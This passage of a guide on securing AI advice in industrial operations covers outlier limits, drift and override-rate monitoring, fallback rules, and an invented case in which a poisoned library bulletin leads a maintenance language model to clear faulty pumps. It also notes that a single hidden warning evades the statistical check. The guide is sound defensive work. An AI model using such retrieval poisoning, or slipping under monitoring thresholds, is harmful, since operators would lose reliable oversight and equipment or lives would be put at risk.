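The outlier method in the example, statistical process control, compares each new value with the normal range. Suppose a model usually gives warnings for 20 of 200 machines a week. If the warnings are independent, the weekly number has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. Limits set three standard deviations either side of 20 are about 7 and 33. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because a week with only three warnings could mean that somebody is suppressing them. But an attacker who hides the warning for one machine changes the count from 20 to 19, which this method will not detect.

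Drift is a gradual change in the cases, or in how they relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. A plant can compare this month's vibration readings with those in the training data and investigate if the distribution has changed, since a new production process and an intruder can cause the same change. It should keep the training data as the fixed baseline, so that slow manipulation can't shift it. Monitoring inputs gives an earlier signal than monitoring accuracy because, as Rao and colleagues report, correct answers to check against often arrive late or not at all.

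Operators' behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose the override rate, the share of advice that operators reject or change, falls from 6 per cent in January to 2 per cent in June. The table shows two explanations, assuming for simplicity that operators never reject correct advice and always judge correctly when they decide without seeing the advice.

| | January | June, if the advice improved | June, if checking declined |
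|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that is wrong | 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Wrong advice that operators catch | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Override rate | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All cases in which operators follow wrong advice | 4% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Agreement between advice and judgements made without it | 90% | 97% | 90% |

The same fall in overrides could mean that wrong decisions have dropped by two-thirds or doubled. The last row distinguishes the two cases. If operators judge a small random sample of cases before seeing the advice, rising agreement between their judgments and the advice suggests that the advice has improved, while steady agreement suggests that operators have stopped checking it. Inserting known errors tests more directly whether they are checking. A sudden rise in overrides also needs investigating, because operators may have noticed an attack before any software detected it.

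Each measure needs a limit, a named person to respond when the measure crosses it, and a first action for that person to take. Participants in NIST's workshops said that organisations often lack baselines and thresholds, and that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. NIST's overlay outline lists log review and continuous monitoring, but has no AI-specific advice on either yet.

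### Switching to the fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC leave each operator to choose its own thresholds for returning to non-AI methods. A plant might choose rules like these:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Confirmed tampering with inputs, model or advice | Switch off the affected advice at once |
| Sensor data missing for an hour | Show "no prediction" and begin manual rounds |
| Weekly warnings outside the normal range, unexplained after four hours | Switch off and investigate |
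| Operators miss more than half of the inserted errors in a month | Require an independent measurement for every dangerous decision |

People argue less about thresholds if they agree on them before an incident. During an incident, someone will want to wait for more data, and the system is usually most useful when the workload is highest.

The shift supervisor should be able to switch the advice off without asking anyone. Switching it back on should require two people, one of them from outside the operations team. It makes sense for stopping to be easier, because an unnecessary shutdown affects some inspections, while a delay can lead to the loss of a machine or a life.

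The fallback also needs enough staff. If a plant has 200 machines and a manual inspection takes 20 minutes, a weekly round takes about 67 hours. A team with 60 hours a week can't complete it, so the plant has to decide beforehand which machines can wait. It should assume that the fallback may last for weeks, because an attacker may trigger it deliberately.

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check the system's output against other sensors, including their own senses, to keep up the manual skills that the fallback requires. Working a full shift with the system off every few months is a better test of those skills. The plant should measure how long staff take to notice the problem, switch the system off and make their first sound decision without it. A drill announced a week ahead mostly tests the last two. Microsoft likewise recommends rehearsing the incident response periodically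 and tracking how it performs.

### An incident from first sign to recovery

In this invented example, a water company's language model answers maintenance questions using a library of manuals. A technician asks about a pump, and the model answers that it is fit to run. On 14 April, her handheld meter shows the pump vibrating at 8.4 millimetres per second, above the manufacturer's limit of 7. A second meter gives the same reading.

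The shift supervisor switches off the assistant's advice on vibration within half an hour. He doesn't need to know first whether this is an attack or an ordinary error. Operators go back to the manufacturer's printed limits. Before anyone tries to fix the problem, the security team copies the logs, the library and the model's settings, because a hasty repair could destroy the evidence.

The log shows that the assistant relied on a bulletin that listed 9 millimetres per second as normal after an overhaul. Somebody added the bulletin on 3 March through a contractor's account. The contractor knows nothing about it, and the login came from an unfamiliar address. The team disables the account, checks for other changes by the intruder, and finds none.

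At this point, many companies would delete the page, change the passwords and restart the assistant. The assistant would then give correct advice, but the pumps it had wrongly cleared would still be running. The most easily forgotten step is to find and review past decisions that relied on corrupted advice. Microsoft's guidance covers tracing models, responding to incidents and restoring service, but not this step. A participant in one of NIST's workshops asked whether there was a way to backtrack if harm arises, which suggests that the gap is common.

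The company starts from 3 March, when the false bulletin arrived. In the 42 days since then, the assistant has answered 1,150 questions about 600 pumps, and 64 of the answers used the bulletin. Engineers rerun those 64 questions several times each without it. For 41 pumps, the advice changes from "keep running" to "repair". Staff have already repaired six of these for other reasons. Inspecting the other 35 takes about 12 hours, and nine turn out to have damaged bearings. Without a record of inputs and sources, the engineers would have had to inspect all 600 pumps, which would have taken 200 hours. If the log hadn't shown when the bulletin arrived, they would have had to start from the last date they knew the library was sound.

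The false advice may also have spread beyond the log. A supervisor might have learned from the assistant that 9 is normal and told two trainees. The company therefore tells all its technicians about the false limit. It also removes maintenance records where the bulletin led someone to write "no repair needed", so that its failure model isn't trained on them.

To recover, the company restores the 2 March version of the library and adds back the genuine pages that staff have since reviewed. Testers then repeat the attack and try new versions of it. For two weeks, the assistant runs alongside the manual process without influencing decisions. Two people approve its return. The company now also requires a second person to approve any library page that contains a safety limit.

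In hiring, the equivalent review would mean finding and reconsidering applicants whom a corrupted ranking had excluded. This is slower and more embarrassing than inspecting a pump, since the job may already be filled and the company has to explain to applicants why it is contacting them. The company still has to do it, and the plan should specify who is responsible.

### Reporting the incident

Several laws may require a company to report the same incident, and their deadlines can overlap. Article 33 of the GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A breach includes unlawful alteration of data as well as theft, so an intruder who changes one applicant's record may trigger the duty to notify even if no data leave the company. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending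 the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rule is in force.

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers many operators in energy, water and health. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 73 will require providers to report serious incidents within 15 days at most, and sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that only uses the system will have to report such incidents to the provider immediately. The water company should inform its supplier as well as the authorities, because other customers may have the same false bulletin.

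Beyond these duties, CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage operators to share information about AI incidents voluntarily and point them to a CISA playbook for doing so. People are often unsure where to send a report. Participants in NIST's workshops, for example, didn't know whether to report bad model behaviour to the same place as an ordinary software vulnerability. A company can save time by listing each contact and its reporting deadline in the incident plan.

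Public records of attacks on AI advice are still poor. Rao and colleagues note that each incident database uses its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The hidden instructions in research papers are among the best-documented real attempts. A successful attack may never appear in a database, because the people it misled will usually think they made an ordinary mistake.
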